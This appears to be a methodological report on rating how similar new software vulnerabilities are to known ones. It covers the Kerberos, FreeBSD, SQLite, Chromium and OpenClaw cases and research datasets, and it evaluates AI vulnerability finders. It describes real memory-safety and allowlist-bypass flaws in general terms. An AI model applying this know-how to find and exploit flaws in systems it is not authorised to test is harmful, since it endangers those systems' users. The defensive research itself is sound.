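| 1011 | Function, class and codebase | SaveData frees some text and then reads it, with no script involved | Level 3 |
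| 0110 | Pattern and class | An independently written PDF viewer uses a form object after a script has destroyed it | Level 4 |
| 1110 | Function, pattern and class | A company adds an unguarded call to its own copy of SaveData, and the call can run a script that destroys the list box | Level 4 |
| 1010 | Function and class | The company's copy of SaveData frees some text and then reads it | Level 4 |
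| 1001 | Function and codebase | SaveData writes past the end of a list | Unrelated |
| 1000 | Function | The company's copy of SaveData writes past the end of a list | Unrelated |
| 0001 | Codebase | PDFium's font code writes past the end of a list | Unrelated |

The rubric still gives each of these pairs a result, but a reader can no longer work out the answers from that result. Counting the yes answers would not help, because a pair with two could be 0011, 0110, 1010 or 1001, and only 0011 is on the ladder.

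Three of the seven would disappear if a copied function in another codebase never counted as the "same function". That would leave nine combinations, four of them off the ladder, but the scale would then have no way to record copying between codebases. Reordering the questions doesn't solve the problem either. If the question about the pattern came before the one about the codebase, 0110 would fit the ladder but 0011, currently level 3, would not.

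Some of the 12 logically possible combinations may be rare in practice, but 0001, two different mistakes in one program, must be extremely common. Dong and colleagues set out to find pairs graded 0110, such as their match between LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two separate programs for training language models. A study of such software would put many of its most interesting results at level 4, together with pairs that share nothing except a class.

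### Two scales instead of one

The alternative is to grade location and cause separately. The location scale, which includes code lineage, has four grades, and the cause scale has three. Together they have 12 cells, one for each combination:

| Location and lineage | Same pattern | Same class only | Different class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same function | 1111 (level 1) | 1011 | 1001 |
| Another function in the same codebase | 0111 (level 2) | 0011 (level 3) | 0001 |
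| A copy of the function in a different codebase | 1110 | 1010 | 1000 |
| Other code in a different codebase | 0110 | 0010 (level 4) | 0000 (unrelated) |

The table also shows that on the single ladder, only the location changes from level 1 to level 2, only the cause from level 2 to level 3, and only the location again from level 3 to level 4. Neighbouring levels can therefore differ in either location or cause, depending on where they are on the scale.

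The ladder is simpler for readers, who get one number per pair. It saves raters very little work, since they answer the same four questions under either design.

It also loses more information. Levels 1 and 2 each contain a single combination, but level 3 contains two, and level 4 and "unrelated" contain four each. A maintainer who wants to know whether a patch was incomplete cares most about location. Someone testing whether an AI system can recognise an old mistake in unfamiliar code cares about both scales, but level 4 does not separate finding the same pattern from finding only the same class.

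The ladder's biggest advantage is in reporting. A study can print its counts in one row, whereas 30 pairs spread over a 12-cell table would leave many cells empty or nearly so. Printing separate totals for location and cause can hide real differences. Suppose system A finds ten flaws with the seed's pattern in other codebases and ten in the seed's codebase that share only the seed's class. System B finds ten with the seed's pattern in the seed's codebase and ten elsewhere that share only its class. Both systems have ten of each cause and ten of each location, so only the full table would show that they found quite different things.

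Two scales also leave some pairs unranked. A flaw with the same pattern in an unrelated program is closer to the seed in cause than the bookmark flaw is, but further in location. The ladder ranks the bookmark flaw as closer because its first question is about the codebase. With two scales, anyone who wants a single ranking has to decide which scale matters more.

Even the location scale involves a judgement. It places a copied function in another codebase further away than an unrelated function in the same codebase, because a different team has to fix the copy. Someone more interested in how flaws spread through copying might reverse those two grades.

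Separate scales also let a study measure agreement on each scale. Raters may agree almost perfectly on location, which they can check in the code, but disagree about cause, and a single agreement score for the ladder would blend the two results.

The best form would therefore record location and cause separately and work out the level from them, since the two grades always determine the level but can't be recovered from it. A study could then publish the full table, along with the single row of counts for readers who want it.

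## Documented pairs that are hard to grade

The rubric's invented companions were designed to fit their levels, and published cases fit less neatly. In each of the five cases below, two careful raters could follow a sensible rule and reach different grades. The people who found and fixed these flaws never used the four-level scale, so the grades and the suggested repairs to the rubric are this report's own.

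### FreeBSD and MIT Kerberos

Kerberos lets computers on a network prove their identity to one another. In September 2007 MIT, which develops a version of it, disclosed CVE-2007-3999, a flaw in the function svcauth_gss_validate. This function copies the sender's credential from an incoming message into a 128-byte space (MIT, 2007). An earlier step rejects credentials longer than 400 bytes, but nothing checks that the credential fits in the space. This is the same mistake as in read_name, except that here the input has a length limit, which is too high.

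In March 2026 the developers of FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, disclosed CVE-2026-4747. Their advisory (FreeBSD, 2026) describes a routine that copies part of a packet into a space that may be too small, and credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The routine is a function called svc_rpc_gss_validate, and the credential can again be up to 400 bytes long (Johnston, *rpcsec_gss*, 2026). The space is again 128 bytes, according to a critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick* (2026).

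The MIT and FreeBSD patches are nearly identical. Both functions write eight four-byte fields into a 128-byte space, which leaves 96 bytes for the credential. MIT's patch rounds the credential's length up to a multiple of four, adds 32, and rejects the message if the total exceeds 128. FreeBSD's patch subtracts 32 from the size of the space and rejects any credential longer than the result. Because 96 is a multiple of four, both checks reject the same lengths despite MIT's rounding.

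The source history supports the claim of shared ancestry. FreeBSD's *svc_auth_gss.c* is a copy of MIT's file, and its copyright notice from 2000 names the University of Michigan and the programmer Dug Song. FreeBSD's *svc_rpcsec_gss.c*, the file in the kernel (the core of the operating system) that contained the 2026 flaw, has the same notice. Doug Rabson added FreeBSD's implementation, a library for ordinary programs, in August 2008, eleven months after MIT's patch. In FreeBSD's change log, he described it as "based on an old implementation from the University of Michigan", with many changes of his own. He added the kernel version that November (Rabson, 2008, *svn commit*).

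MIT and FreeBSD therefore seem to have taken the code from Michigan separately. The Michigan original probably contained the flaw, since both later versions rebuild the message header in the same way and then make the same mistake, but confirming this would require the original file.

If the four levels are read as a plain list, both level 1 and level 4 fit this pair. FreeBSD's function is a modified relative of MIT's, and the rubric counts a copied function as the same function, so a rater who starts at the top of the list stops at level 1. A rater who asks the questions in the rubric's order finds at the second question that the codebases differ, and stops at level 4.

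The order of the questions resolves that conflict, but the rubric's rule on duplicates creates another. Under that rule, a report is a duplicate if the seed's patch would remove the flaw, even in another product's unpatched copy. MIT's check would probably work almost as written in FreeBSD's function, which uses the same variable names, so FreeBSD's flaw would count as a duplicate and the pair would have no level. But FreeBSD's flaw has its own CVE identifier, even though the CVE Program forbids a second identifier for shared code. Whoever assigned it may have decided that Rabson's changes had made the code FreeBSD's own, or may not have known about MIT's flaw, which FreeBSD's advisory doesn't mention.

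Even "different codebase" is debatable. FreeBSD's source tree contains MIT's file, including the 2007 check, and FreeBSD replaced one of its security libraries with MIT's version in August 2025, according to the change log in FreeBSD's *librpcsec_gss*. The repaired function and its unrepaired variants may therefore have been in the same repository for months. The rubric still counts two codebases because each project's maintainers repair their own code.

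The public records are of limited help with the other questions. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4747* (2026) classifies the newer flaw as a "Stack-based Buffer Overflow", but CIRCL's *CVE-2007-3999* (2007) gives no weakness type for the older one, so the rater has to classify it. Under Dong and colleagues' definition, the rater would also have to compare trust boundaries, and FreeBSD's advisory is inconsistent about them. It says an attacker need not authenticate first, then attributes the attack on the kernel to "an authenticated user".

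To fix this problem, the rubric could limit duplicates to the seed's own codebase and to products that take their patches from it. A copy that another team maintains separately would then form a pair with the seed. The two-scale form already has a cell for this pair, which covers the same pattern in a copy of the function in a different codebase. Raters should have to cite evidence that the code was copied, such as a copyright notice or a commit message, because two teams that implement the same standard can write similar code independently.

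MidnightBSD's *MNBSD-2026-12* (2026) is easier to grade. MidnightBSD is an operating system derived from FreeBSD, and its advisory repeats FreeBSD's description almost word for word. If MidnightBSD's developers simply adopted FreeBSD's patch, the report is a duplicate under the repaired rule too.

### Did the model remember the old flaw?

The FreeBSD flaw also caused a dispute about how the AI system found it. According to the blog flyingpenguin, Anthropic wrote at the launch of Mythos Preview that the model had "fully autonomously identified and then exploited" the flaw. The blog calls the discovery "just retrieval", arguing that MIT had fixed the same code in 2007 and that the fix was in the model's training data, so the model only had to recognise an old mistake in a second place.

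The blog also reports a reply from Carlini, who works at Anthropic, confirming that he had used Mythos Preview. He had written a program that directs a model to hunt for vulnerabilities, changed its target from Linux to FreeBSD, and started it. The model then found the flaw and ranked it as the most severe. A second, similar program directed the model to write the attack. Carlini added that Anthropic had presented the case as an example of exploitation, not detection.

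None of this shows whether the model remembered the 2007 flaw. The blog gives no evidence about the training data, though a public advisory more than eighteen years old could easily be in it. Even if the advisory was included, the model may not have used it. The mistake is also visible when the 400-byte limit is compared with the 128-byte space, so a model could have found it by reading the function.

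The blog's other main argument fits poorly with the claim of retrieval. To show that detecting the flaw is an ordinary ability, the blog cites a test by the company AISLE. All eight open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in the test detected the flaw, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters. But if small models can spot the overflow by reading the code, a large model doesn't need to remember the old flaw. The small models might also have remembered the old flaw. The test can't rule that out, because AISLE ran it in April, after FreeBSD had published the new flaw.

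A third possible explanation is that the copy of FreeBSD the model searched included MIT's repaired file, and that the model read the check there and found that it was missing elsewhere. That would be ordinary variant analysis with a seed that nobody had declared.

All three explanations lead to the same bug report and the same grade, so the resemblance between the flaws can't show which explanation is correct. If MIT's flaw appears in the model's logs before the model singles out the function, that would support the claim of recall. Its absence would prove little, because a model may use what it has learned without writing it down.

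To test whether the model remembers FreeBSD's flaw, researchers could give it the original function many times, and equally often a disguised version with different names and rearranged code. If the model found the flaw more often in the original, memory might be the reason, but disguised code may also be harder to read. The researchers would therefore need to run the same comparison on newly written functions with the same mistake. Only a larger drop in the detection rate for FreeBSD's function than for the new ones would suggest recall.

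### Big Sleep's starting point in SQLite

The SQLite flaw from 2024 is hard to grade because it is unclear what can count as a seed. Google Project Zero collected recent commits (saved changes to the code) from SQLite's repository and removed the trivial ones. The Big Sleep agent, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro at the time, received a commit's message and changed lines and looked for related problems that might remain. The agent therefore started from a code change that nobody had described as a vulnerability fix.

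According to the agent, the commit corrected how SQLite looks up conditions shared between branches of a database query. The agent guessed that the old code could produce slow or incorrect results. It began with two functions the commit changed and tried to run a modified version of the commit's test. The attempt failed because a component was missing, so the agent looked for another kind of table to test with and chose generate_series, which produces sequences of numbers.

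The function that plans queries for that kind of table, seriesBestIndex, didn't allow for a column number of −1. SQLite normally numbers columns from zero but uses −1 for a row's own identifier, so the function could write to memory before the start of a list.

A rater could reasonably conclude that the pair can't be rated, because a seed is a known vulnerability, and neither the agent's guess nor the commit's role in the search establishes that the commit fixed one. Another rater might accept whatever the finder started from as the seed and put the pair at level 3, since by the agent's account both mistakes are in SQLite and involve a number that doesn't refer to what the code assumes. But that class is very broad. If the class is "writing outside a reserved space", the old mistake probably doesn't belong to it, which would make the pair unrelated.

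The rating form should therefore have separate fields for the starting point and the seed. Anything can be a starting point, including a crash or a conference talk. Google Project Zero chose SQLite because another team had found a different flaw there earlier that year, and nobody would grade the distance from that flaw. A starting point becomes a seed only if a rater can describe the mistake it repaired and show that the mistake was a vulnerability.

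If the commit fails that test, the rater can look for the closest earlier bug. Google Project Zero notes that all code using the column number has to handle −1. If developers had previously fixed another kind of table that didn't handle −1, that fix would be a much better seed than the commit, and the pair would be at level 2.

The phrase "loosely related" may also refer to a connection that the scale doesn't record. One of the two functions the agent started with, whereLoopAddVirtualOne, leads to seriesBestIndex when a query uses generate_series. On the location scale, seriesBestIndex is just another function in the same codebase, no closer than code in a distant part of SQLite. A note about the connection would help maintainers, but a separate grade for it would add another boundary for raters to disagree about.

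### Incomplete fixes in Chromium

The first in a series of reports that Zheng and colleagues discuss under CVE-2024-8193, dated 16 August 2024, described an integer overflow in Skia, Chromium's graphics library. When Skia combines several drawing operations into one, it adds up the numbers it later uses to reserve memory. If the total wraps around, Skia reserves too little. The report concerned MeshOp, one type of drawing operation. Over the following month, a search of MeshOp's siblings, which have their own versions of the combining function, turned up four high-severity vulnerabilities.

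Zheng and colleagues call the series an "incomplete fix" in one place and describe the later bugs as "similar caller" variants in another. Each description follows from a reasonable definition of a vulnerability. If the vulnerability is that Skia doesn't check its totals when it combines operations, repairing MeshOp removed only part of it and the later reports concern the rest, so there is no pair to grade. If a vulnerability is anything developers can fix independently, each sibling that needed its own check had its own vulnerability, which forms a level 2 pair with the flaw in MeshOp.

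In a precedent from 2007, two competent organisations differed on whether the overflow left by MIT's first patch for a flaw was a separate vulnerability. The patch, released on 4 September, still allowed an overflow of 32 bytes, presumably because it ignored the eight fields that share the space with the credential. MIT revised the patch the next day and treated the correction as part of the same vulnerability, but the remaining overflow has its own CVE identifier, as Launchpad's *CVE 2007-4743* records.

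"Incomplete fix" can also cover very different events. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, developers repaired a function in Chromium's Linux version but not its identical counterpart for Lacros, an experimental Google platform. In another, a function in Chromium's password manager used an object after a call that could have destroyed it. Developers had already added a check after the same call elsewhere, under bug number 995321, but that repair is almost certainly older than the flawed code and so could not have included it. The flawed code dates from July 2023. Chromium numbered its bugs in order, and the list box bug from 2023 has the much higher number 1444581.

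The rubric can avoid the phrase by asking raters what remained after the seed's first public patch, and when it got there:

| What remained or appeared after the patch | Example | Suggested result |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired operation still fails in the same way on some input | MIT's first patch | Failed repair, counted separately and without a level |
| Another operation in the same function lacks the check | The nickname in read_name | Level 1 |
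| Another function already had the flaw | Skia's sibling operations; the Lacros function | Level 2, marked "missed" |
| Somebody later wrote new code with the same flaw | The password manager | Level 2, marked "later" |

The first row requires a change to the rubric, which would otherwise put MIT's leftover flaw at level 1. A failed repair shows that the developers didn't test the patch well enough, but it is very weak evidence about anyone's ability to find similar flaws elsewhere. Whether a flaw was "missed" or introduced "later" doesn't affect how closely it resembles the original, so that distinction belongs in a note beside the level. Maintainers would still want to know, because they could have found a missed flaw with a wider search at the time, whereas a later one calls for better training or an automatic check on new code.

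A series also has several possible seeds. The overflow that GRAPE later found in Skia, CVE-2025-0436, comes from an unchecked addition. The flaw in MeshOp is also an addition overflow, so a root-cause sentence about unchecked additions fits both, and the pair is at level 2. Zheng and colleagues compare the new flaw most closely with CVE-2024-8636, where the missing check is on a multiplication. A sentence about unchecked multiplications doesn't fit the new flaw, so that pair is at level 3. A rater should grade both pairs and name the seed each time, because a single level for "the Skia variant" wouldn't show which seed was used.

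### LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift

A pair can also be hard to grade even though everybody agrees on the level. One example is Dong and colleagues' match between LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, two separately written training programs. The seed, CVE-2025-53002, is unsafe file loading in LLaMA-Factory, and ms-swift has the same kind of loading. Files that store trained models can contain instructions that run when a program opens them, so a program that loads such a file from an untrusted person without restrictions may run that person's code.

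Both programs perform the same dangerous operation, but the file's location reaches it through function calls in one and inside a command in the other. One rater might define the pattern as the unsafe loading together with the missing restriction, and conclude that the programs share a pattern because both have these. Another rater, perhaps someone who builds search tools, might include the route in the pattern and conclude that the programs share only a class. On the ladder, both raters stop at the question about the codebase and give level 4, so they would count as agreeing perfectly even though they disagree about whether the programs share a pattern. The form with separate scales would record this disagreement, since one rater would enter "same pattern" for the cause and the other "same class only".

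Raters could decide by asking where the repair belongs. If developers would repair both flaws by restricting what the program accepts when it loads the file, the route isn't part of the cause, and the root-cause sentence should leave it out. The route would be part of the cause if the only sensible repair were to stop an outsider's file from reaching the loading step. The first case seems to fit unsafe loading better, so this pair counts as the same pattern in unrelated code.

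The route still matters because raters should establish whether the loading is a vulnerability before they grade the pair. If only the computer's owner can choose the file, it may not be one, because the owner can already run any code there.

A shared library could complicate the answer. Both programs might load the file with the same library function. If the library's developers then made that function safe by default, that one change would remove both flaws, even though each program's developers could also have fixed their own. The rubric also needs a rule for this case, and the simplest is to count flaws as separate when the programs' own developers can fix them separately, regardless of later changes to the library.

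### OpenClaw and causes that stretch

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that carries out tasks on its user's computer. Dong and colleagues started from one bypass of an allowlist, a list of what a program may do or accept. From that bypass they arrived at findings in three parts of OpenClaw: its handling of options in shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), its voice feature for the chat service Discord, and a web view (an embedded browser window) in its Android app.

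Whether these findings share a cause with the seed depends on how abstractly the cause is described. An invented agent with flaws in the same places illustrates this. In the seed, the agent approves a command because its name is on the allowlist, and ignores the file the command will change. In the shell flaw, it also approves a command by name, but ignores an option that changes what the command does. The web view checks only the beginning of a page's address. The voice feature never checks who is speaking. The table's last column adds the flaw in Postbox's read_name, which has nothing to do with allowlists.

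| Description of the seed's cause | Shell options | Web view | Discord voice | read_name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent checks a command's name and ignores the rest of the command | Yes | No | No | No |
| The agent checks only part of something before acting on all of it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The program allows something because a permission check is missing or too weak | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
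| The program doesn't check outside input well enough | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four descriptions are true of the seed. Under the first description, only the shell flaw shares the seed's pattern and reaches level 2. Under the third, all three do. The fourth also covers the overflow in a mail reader, but it fits so many vulnerabilities that a match means almost nothing.

One of Zheng and colleagues' published cases is an example of such stretching. The seed is a flaw in VS Code, which kept a folder for the user's shell settings in a temporary directory where certain other users could add instructions that the victim's shell would then run. GRAPE found that VS Code also briefly stores a private key in a temporary directory, where another user can read it. Zheng and colleagues describe the shared cause as keeping sensitive data in a temporary directory. That covers both flaws, but "another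 user can change the shell's settings" would cover only the first. They file both under "Improper Access Control", which is one of the ten broadest headings in the CWE catalogue and could probably cover most allowlist bypasses too.

The rubric already requires the root-cause sentence to be false of at least one other flaw in the same class. If the class is "missing or weak permission checks", this rules out the third description, which covers the whole class. But a writer who wants to include the voice flaw could add "in a feature that connects to another service" to that description. The new sentence would pass the test because it excludes at least one flaw, even though it is still very broad.

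A stricter test would use a panel of comparison flaws. Before the search begins, someone other than the finder would pick 20 known flaws from the seed's class, preferably from the same project. The person who writes the root-cause sentence wouldn't see them. Raters would then count how many of the 20 the sentence fits. Suppose the first description fits one, the second four and the third all 20. A study could publish these counts beside the levels, so that readers would know that a match with the first description is informative, unlike a match with the third.

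Any fixed limit on the count would be arbitrary, since nobody can derive the right breadth of a pattern from first principles. Very narrow sentences also cause problems, as the list box example showed. A study could set a limit before it starts, such as five in 20, and report how many grades would change if the limit were two or ten. If most changed, its levels would depend more on the wording than on the flaws.

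A rater who chooses the class after reading both flaws can almost always find a heading that covers them, especially when the catalogue has few headings at that level. The organisers should therefore also fix the list of permitted classes in advance and exclude the ten broadest headings.

### What single cases can establish

One well-documented pair is enough to show that a boundary fails. If the duplicate rule and the question about codebases lead to conflicting answers for FreeBSD's flaw, the rubric needs fixing, even if such pairs are rare.

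These five cases were chosen because they are hard to grade, so they can't show how often such pairs occur. A random sample might consist mostly of obvious copies and obviously unrelated mistakes. The cases also don't show that experts would disagree, since nine out of ten raters might choose the same grade even when two are defensible. Each repair fits the case that prompted it, so testing it requires new pairs that nobody had in mind when writing the rules.

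## Collections of variants labelled by researchers and by software

A larger collection might show how often hard pairs occur. Three research teams have sorted large numbers of vulnerabilities by resemblance, each to build or test a search tool. Zheng and colleagues sorted reports of flaws in Chromium, Wu and colleagues patches to the Linux kernel, and Dong and colleagues flaws in software for running AI models. None of the teams graded pairs on an ordered scale. People assigned the labels in all three collections, but none of the papers reports how often two people working separately chose the same label.

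| | GRAPE (Chromium) | BugStone (Linux) | InfraScope (AI software) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 342 bug reports, 252 of them on memory corruption | 1,910 patches | 131 suspected flaws that three search tools reported |
| Labellers | The researchers; number not stated | Six security researchers | Not stated for the suspected flaws; for other labels, two authors and a third to settle differences |
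| Rule for inclusion | Shares the pattern of an earlier vulnerability, and the finder used knowledge of it | At least two patches correct the same misuse | The suspected flaw is a potential vulnerability |
| Result | 32 variants | 80 patterns covering 850 patches | 69 potential vulnerabilities, 24 of which InfraScope found |
| Agreement between people | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

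### Where the flaws came from

Zheng and colleagues collected reports from October 2023 to October 2024 for which Google had paid a bounty. They left out internal reports and those from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzing system. Of the remaining 342 reports, 252 concerned memory corruption, 71 concerned logic errors, and 19 described ways to bypass a security defence. They sorted only the memory-corruption reports into variants and distinct bugs, and found 32 variants, or 12.7%. In their introduction, they give the share as about 10%, which fits only if one divides the 32 by all 342 reports, including the 90 they did not sort.

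The choice of reports probably raised the share of variants, because it left out bugs that ClusterFuzz found. A fuzzer does not start from a known flaw, so those bugs would normally have counted as distinct. Leaving out internal reports could have raised or lowered the share, because Google's own developers also search for variants of a reported bug.

Wu and colleagues started from 23 studies from leading security conferences that had looked for bugs in the Linux kernel. They matched the authors' names and email addresses to patches that the kernel's maintainers had accepted, which gave them 29 people and 1,910 patches. They sorted the patches by hand and found 80 recurring patterns, which covered 850 of the patches. Another 39 each corrected a misuse that no other patch in the set corrected. The remaining 1,021 were out of scope, for example because they changed what the code does or required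 following the program through several functions to understand them.

In this sample, 45% of the patches belong to a recurring pattern, but the share of all kernel bugs that have relatives may be different. Many of the 23 studies had built tools that look for one kind of mistake, and such tools find many similar bugs. Any of the 39 patches labelled "single" may also have a relative that the researchers didn't sort by hand, since the kernel's history contains over a million patches.

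Zheng and colleagues also cite a Google review of zero-days (vulnerabilities that attackers exploit before the developers have a fix) exploited in 2022. They say over 40% were variants of known bugs, a much higher figure than their own 12.7%, but they don't say how Google decided what counted as a variant. Google could hardly have used their rule, which depends on what the finder knew, because outsiders seldom learn what an attacker knew. Attackers may rely on variants more than bounty hunters do, or Google may have counted looser resemblances. Without Google's criteria, we can't draw a conclusion from the difference between the two figures.

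### What the labels record

The count of 32 Chromium variants is a minimum, because any bug found independently counts as distinct. The 220 distinct bugs may include others just as close to an earlier flaw, so they can't be assumed to be examples of unrelated pairs.

The researchers also labelled the 32 variants using four properties that describe how a variant resembles its seed. They counted 2 code clones, 11 similar callers, 13 same callees and 9 same callee chains. That makes 35 labels, so if every variant has at least one, no more than three have more than one. This is surprisingly few, given how much the definitions overlap. Perhaps the labellers usually recorded only the property they noticed first.

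The paper's labels for the combo box bug, which GRAPE found later, support that suspicion. The paper labels the bug a similar caller variant in an appendix, but its overview of GRAPE's discoveries lists only same callee and same callee chain variants for the bug's pattern. Either label is defensible, because the bug fits both descriptions. The mismatch may be an error in a table, but a second, independent labeller would have revealed it.

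The most important feature of BugStone's collection is how broad or narrow its patterns are. Wu and colleagues define a pattern by the function or piece of code that programmers misuse, so failing to check the results of two different functions counts as two patterns. But they also sort their rules into templates with blanks for the names. In one template, a function may fail and return a certain value, so the caller must check the value before using it. This template covers 34 of the 80 patterns, and five templates cover all 80.

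The rubric's root-cause sentence leaves out names from the code, so it would resemble a template more than a rule. The effect on the grades would be large. After setting aside one patch per pattern as the seed, Wu and colleagues had 770 patches left. Two of these drawn at random would share a template about 41% of the time. If the patches were spread evenly over the rules in each template, the two would share a rule only about 2% of the time. Leaving the function's name out of the sentence could therefore yield about twenty times as many "same pattern" pairs from the same patches.

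Dong and colleagues pooled the suspected flaws reported by InfraScope and two other tools, one of them Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and labelled each as a potential vulnerability or as "non-exploitable". These labels record whether a flaw could be dangerous, not whether it resembles a seed. InfraScope found 24 of the 69 potential vulnerabilities, and the paper counts the other 45 as misses. But the paper also explains that the other tools searched more loosely, by type of vulnerability. Some of the 45 may therefore share only a type with the seed, and a tool that looks for variants had no reason to report those, though the labels don't show how many there are.

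The same paper contains a second collection that could be more useful for a future rating study. Dong and colleagues searched 597 public records, identified 251 vulnerabilities in 18 AI software projects, and grouped those with enough detail by what the affected code does and by family of vulnerability. One group has nine cases of unsafe model loading across five projects. Another has eleven cases across seven projects in which an attacker can make the program fetch a web address the attacker chooses. Two flaws from the same group are good candidates for a pair across codebases, though a rater would still have to establish whether they share a pattern or only a class.

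Only one set of labels in the three papers resembles a graded scale of similarity, and it applies to whole repositories. After the AI agent OpenClaw became popular, Dong and colleagues checked 53 new agent projects for imitation. They judged 36 to be similar to OpenClaw, 9 partially similar and 8 dissimilar. They don't define "partially similar", so another team could not repeat the grading.

### Disagreements that nobody counted

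For each of their eight seeds, Dong and colleagues had two authors summarise the vulnerability from the same material, and a third settled the final version. They used a similar procedure to label what each part of a program does. This adjudication probably improves the labels. But suppose two authors label 40 flaws and differ on two, while another pair differs on 20. Once a third person has settled the differences, both teams have a list of 40 labels. A reader has far more reason to trust the first list but can't tell which it is. To measure agreement, a team only needs to compare the two original sets of labels before discarding them.

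Wu and colleagues describe their labellers in more detail. All six have doctorates in relevant fields and between six and thirty years of experience. The researchers don't say whether more than one labeller examined each patch, but they acknowledge that experts word rules differently. One expert might write that a program must free a certain kind of buffer with a matching function. Another might write a similar rule but add "in the error path", meaning the code that runs after something has failed. The second rule excludes a buffer that the program forgets to free when nothing has failed. The researchers give this as an illustration and don't count how often it happened.

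Zheng and colleagues have published their data, so other researchers could label the 252 reports again without seeing the original labels. Comparing the two sets of labels would take little work and give a first measure of agreement on what counts as a "variant", although the second team would have to apply the same rule about discovery.

Their paper also records one disagreement between experts. They sent Google four reports about Chromium's user interface that contained the same analysis. Google's ChromiumOS team downgraded two of them from vulnerabilities to ordinary bugs because they didn't include a working demonstration of an attack. The other two kept their status. A pair requires two vulnerabilities, so one team would see a pair to grade where the other would not. A rating study needs to define in advance what counts as a vulnerability, or its raters may appear to disagree about distance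 when they actually disagree about danger.

### One finding, several pairs

InfraScope's 24 confirmed findings have 32 attributions to seeds (known flaws), because one new flaw can resemble several seeds. Twelve of the 32 attributions are to the unsafe loading flaw in LLaMA-Factory. A study that grades these findings must choose whether to count the 24 new flaws or the 32 pairs of new flaw and seed. A new flaw at level 4 from each of three seeds would count three times at that level if the study counts pairs, but once if it counts flaws.

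BugStone's collection yields 770 pairs if each remaining patch is paired only with its pattern's seed, but at least 5,700 if every patch is paired with every other in its pattern. Over 2,300 of these would come from three patterns, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of patches in a pattern. A reported total could therefore consist largely of pairs from one recurring mistake in kernel code.

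Wu and colleagues also chose each seed at random from its pattern, so it may not be the earliest vulnerability in that pattern. This doesn't affect their test of whether a model can recognise the same mistake elsewhere, but it means that the pairs don't show what anyone could have learned from a known vulnerability at the time.

Even the number of flaws can be uncertain. For one pattern, a multiplication that overflows, Zheng and colleagues count nine new vulnerabilities in the body of their paper but ten in an appendix. They submitted these bugs in two reports, each covering several flaws with similar root causes.

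### Can software apply a written rule?

Software can check whether two flaws are in the same function or repository, provided somebody has recorded where the missing checks belong. Judging whether the flaws share a pattern is harder. The closest test of this is an experiment by Wu and colleagues, who gave language models a function's code from before one of the 770 patches and, separately, from after it. The model had to say whether each version contained the bug. It earned credit for a pair only if it called the unpatched version buggy and the patched version safe, so random guessing would earn credit 25% of the time.

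The researchers varied the hint that the model received: no hint, a patch for another bug with the same pattern, a rule written by a human expert, or a rule that a model had generated from a patch. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model labelled correctly.

| Model | No hint | Another bug's patch | Expert's rule | Generated rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 8B | 16.8 | 39.0 | 57.9 | 52.5 |
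| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.0 | 50.9 | 67.7 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22.0 | 62.6 | 69.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 4 | 17.3 | 63.9 | 72.8 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29.1 | 71.9 | 76.7 | 80.8 |
| o4-mini | 37.3 | 77.8 | 79.9 | 83.1 |

Every model did better with a written rule than with a raw patch. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uneven quality of patches and the irrelevant code around the repair. The result gives some support to the rubric's root-cause sentence, at least for software raters. That sentence may matter less with newer models. All six models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a generated rule's advantage over a patch was 15 percentage points for Llama 4 but only 5 for o4-mini, the most accurate of the six.

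The generated rules also beat the experts' rules for five of the six models, but that comparison is less convincing. Wu and colleagues decided what a good rule should contain after studying the same patches they used to build the test. Their instructions for generating a rule offer three templates, which fit 76 of the 80 patterns in the test. The generated rules therefore had a form that suited the test. An expert who could depart from the templates might do better on a new set of bugs.

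The experiment doesn't test the boundary between levels 2 and 3, which matters most to the four-level scale. The safe examples are all repaired versions of the buggy ones, so the models never had to compare the rule with a different mistake of the same class, as a rater does to tell the two levels apart. A model could label every pair correctly and still put every use-after-free flaw at level 2. Testing the boundary would require unrepaired flaws that belong to the class but don't break the rule.

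A balanced test can also overstate how often software's flags will be right in practice. Half of the test's examples contained the bug, and when Llama 4 flagged one using a generated rule, it was right 92% of the time. Wu and colleagues then ran the same model with 135 rules on 148,664 places in the kernel. It flagged 22,568. The researchers checked a random 400 of these and confirmed 246, or about 62%. The model may have been just as accurate in the kernel as in the test. It wrongly flagged about 7% of the safe examples in the test and, if the 400 are representative, a similar share of the safe places in the kernel, but the kernel had many more safe places for each real bug. Reports of how well software recognises variants should therefore also give the share of examples that were variants.

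The 246 are places where the code breaks a rule in a way likely to cause trouble, but not all of them are vulnerabilities. Twenty-two risk the use of an invalid pointer (a wrong memory address), 80 fail to release memory or another resource, 85 mix up types of number, and the rest include code that merely runs slowly. Other places broke a rule harmlessly. In one, a function failed to release memory after an error, but the functions that called it did so instead. The model couldn't have detected this because it processed one function at a time.

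### Similar code that is already safe

Without a hint, most of the models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often gave both versions of a function the same label, which scores zero. Llama 4 flagged 83% of the buggy versions, but only 54% of the examples it flagged were buggy, compared with 50% if it had flagged every example. The two versions may differ by a single check, and without a hint the model has little information about which check to look for.

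GRAPE had the same difficulty when searching by code pattern. A search of Chromium for only the step that could break a programmer's assumption returned 194 places, 168 of them false alarms. Zheng and colleagues then required that the code go on to do something harmful, such as using a destroyed object, which left 49 places, 23 of them false alarms. In ten of the 23, the code already had protection that GRAPE had failed to recognise. One of these was a call to the function behind the password manager flaw, in a place where the developers had guarded against it. In eight others, the object might well have been destroyed, but the code never used it afterwards.

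A person excluded all 23 within two hours, so the errors were not hard to spot. In a collection that nobody checked, though, a measure based on resemblance alone would wrongly put many of them among the closest variants.

### Similarity scores

Software can also score how similar two texts are instead of applying a rule. In one common method, a model turns each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A formula then compares the lists, giving identical texts a score of 1.

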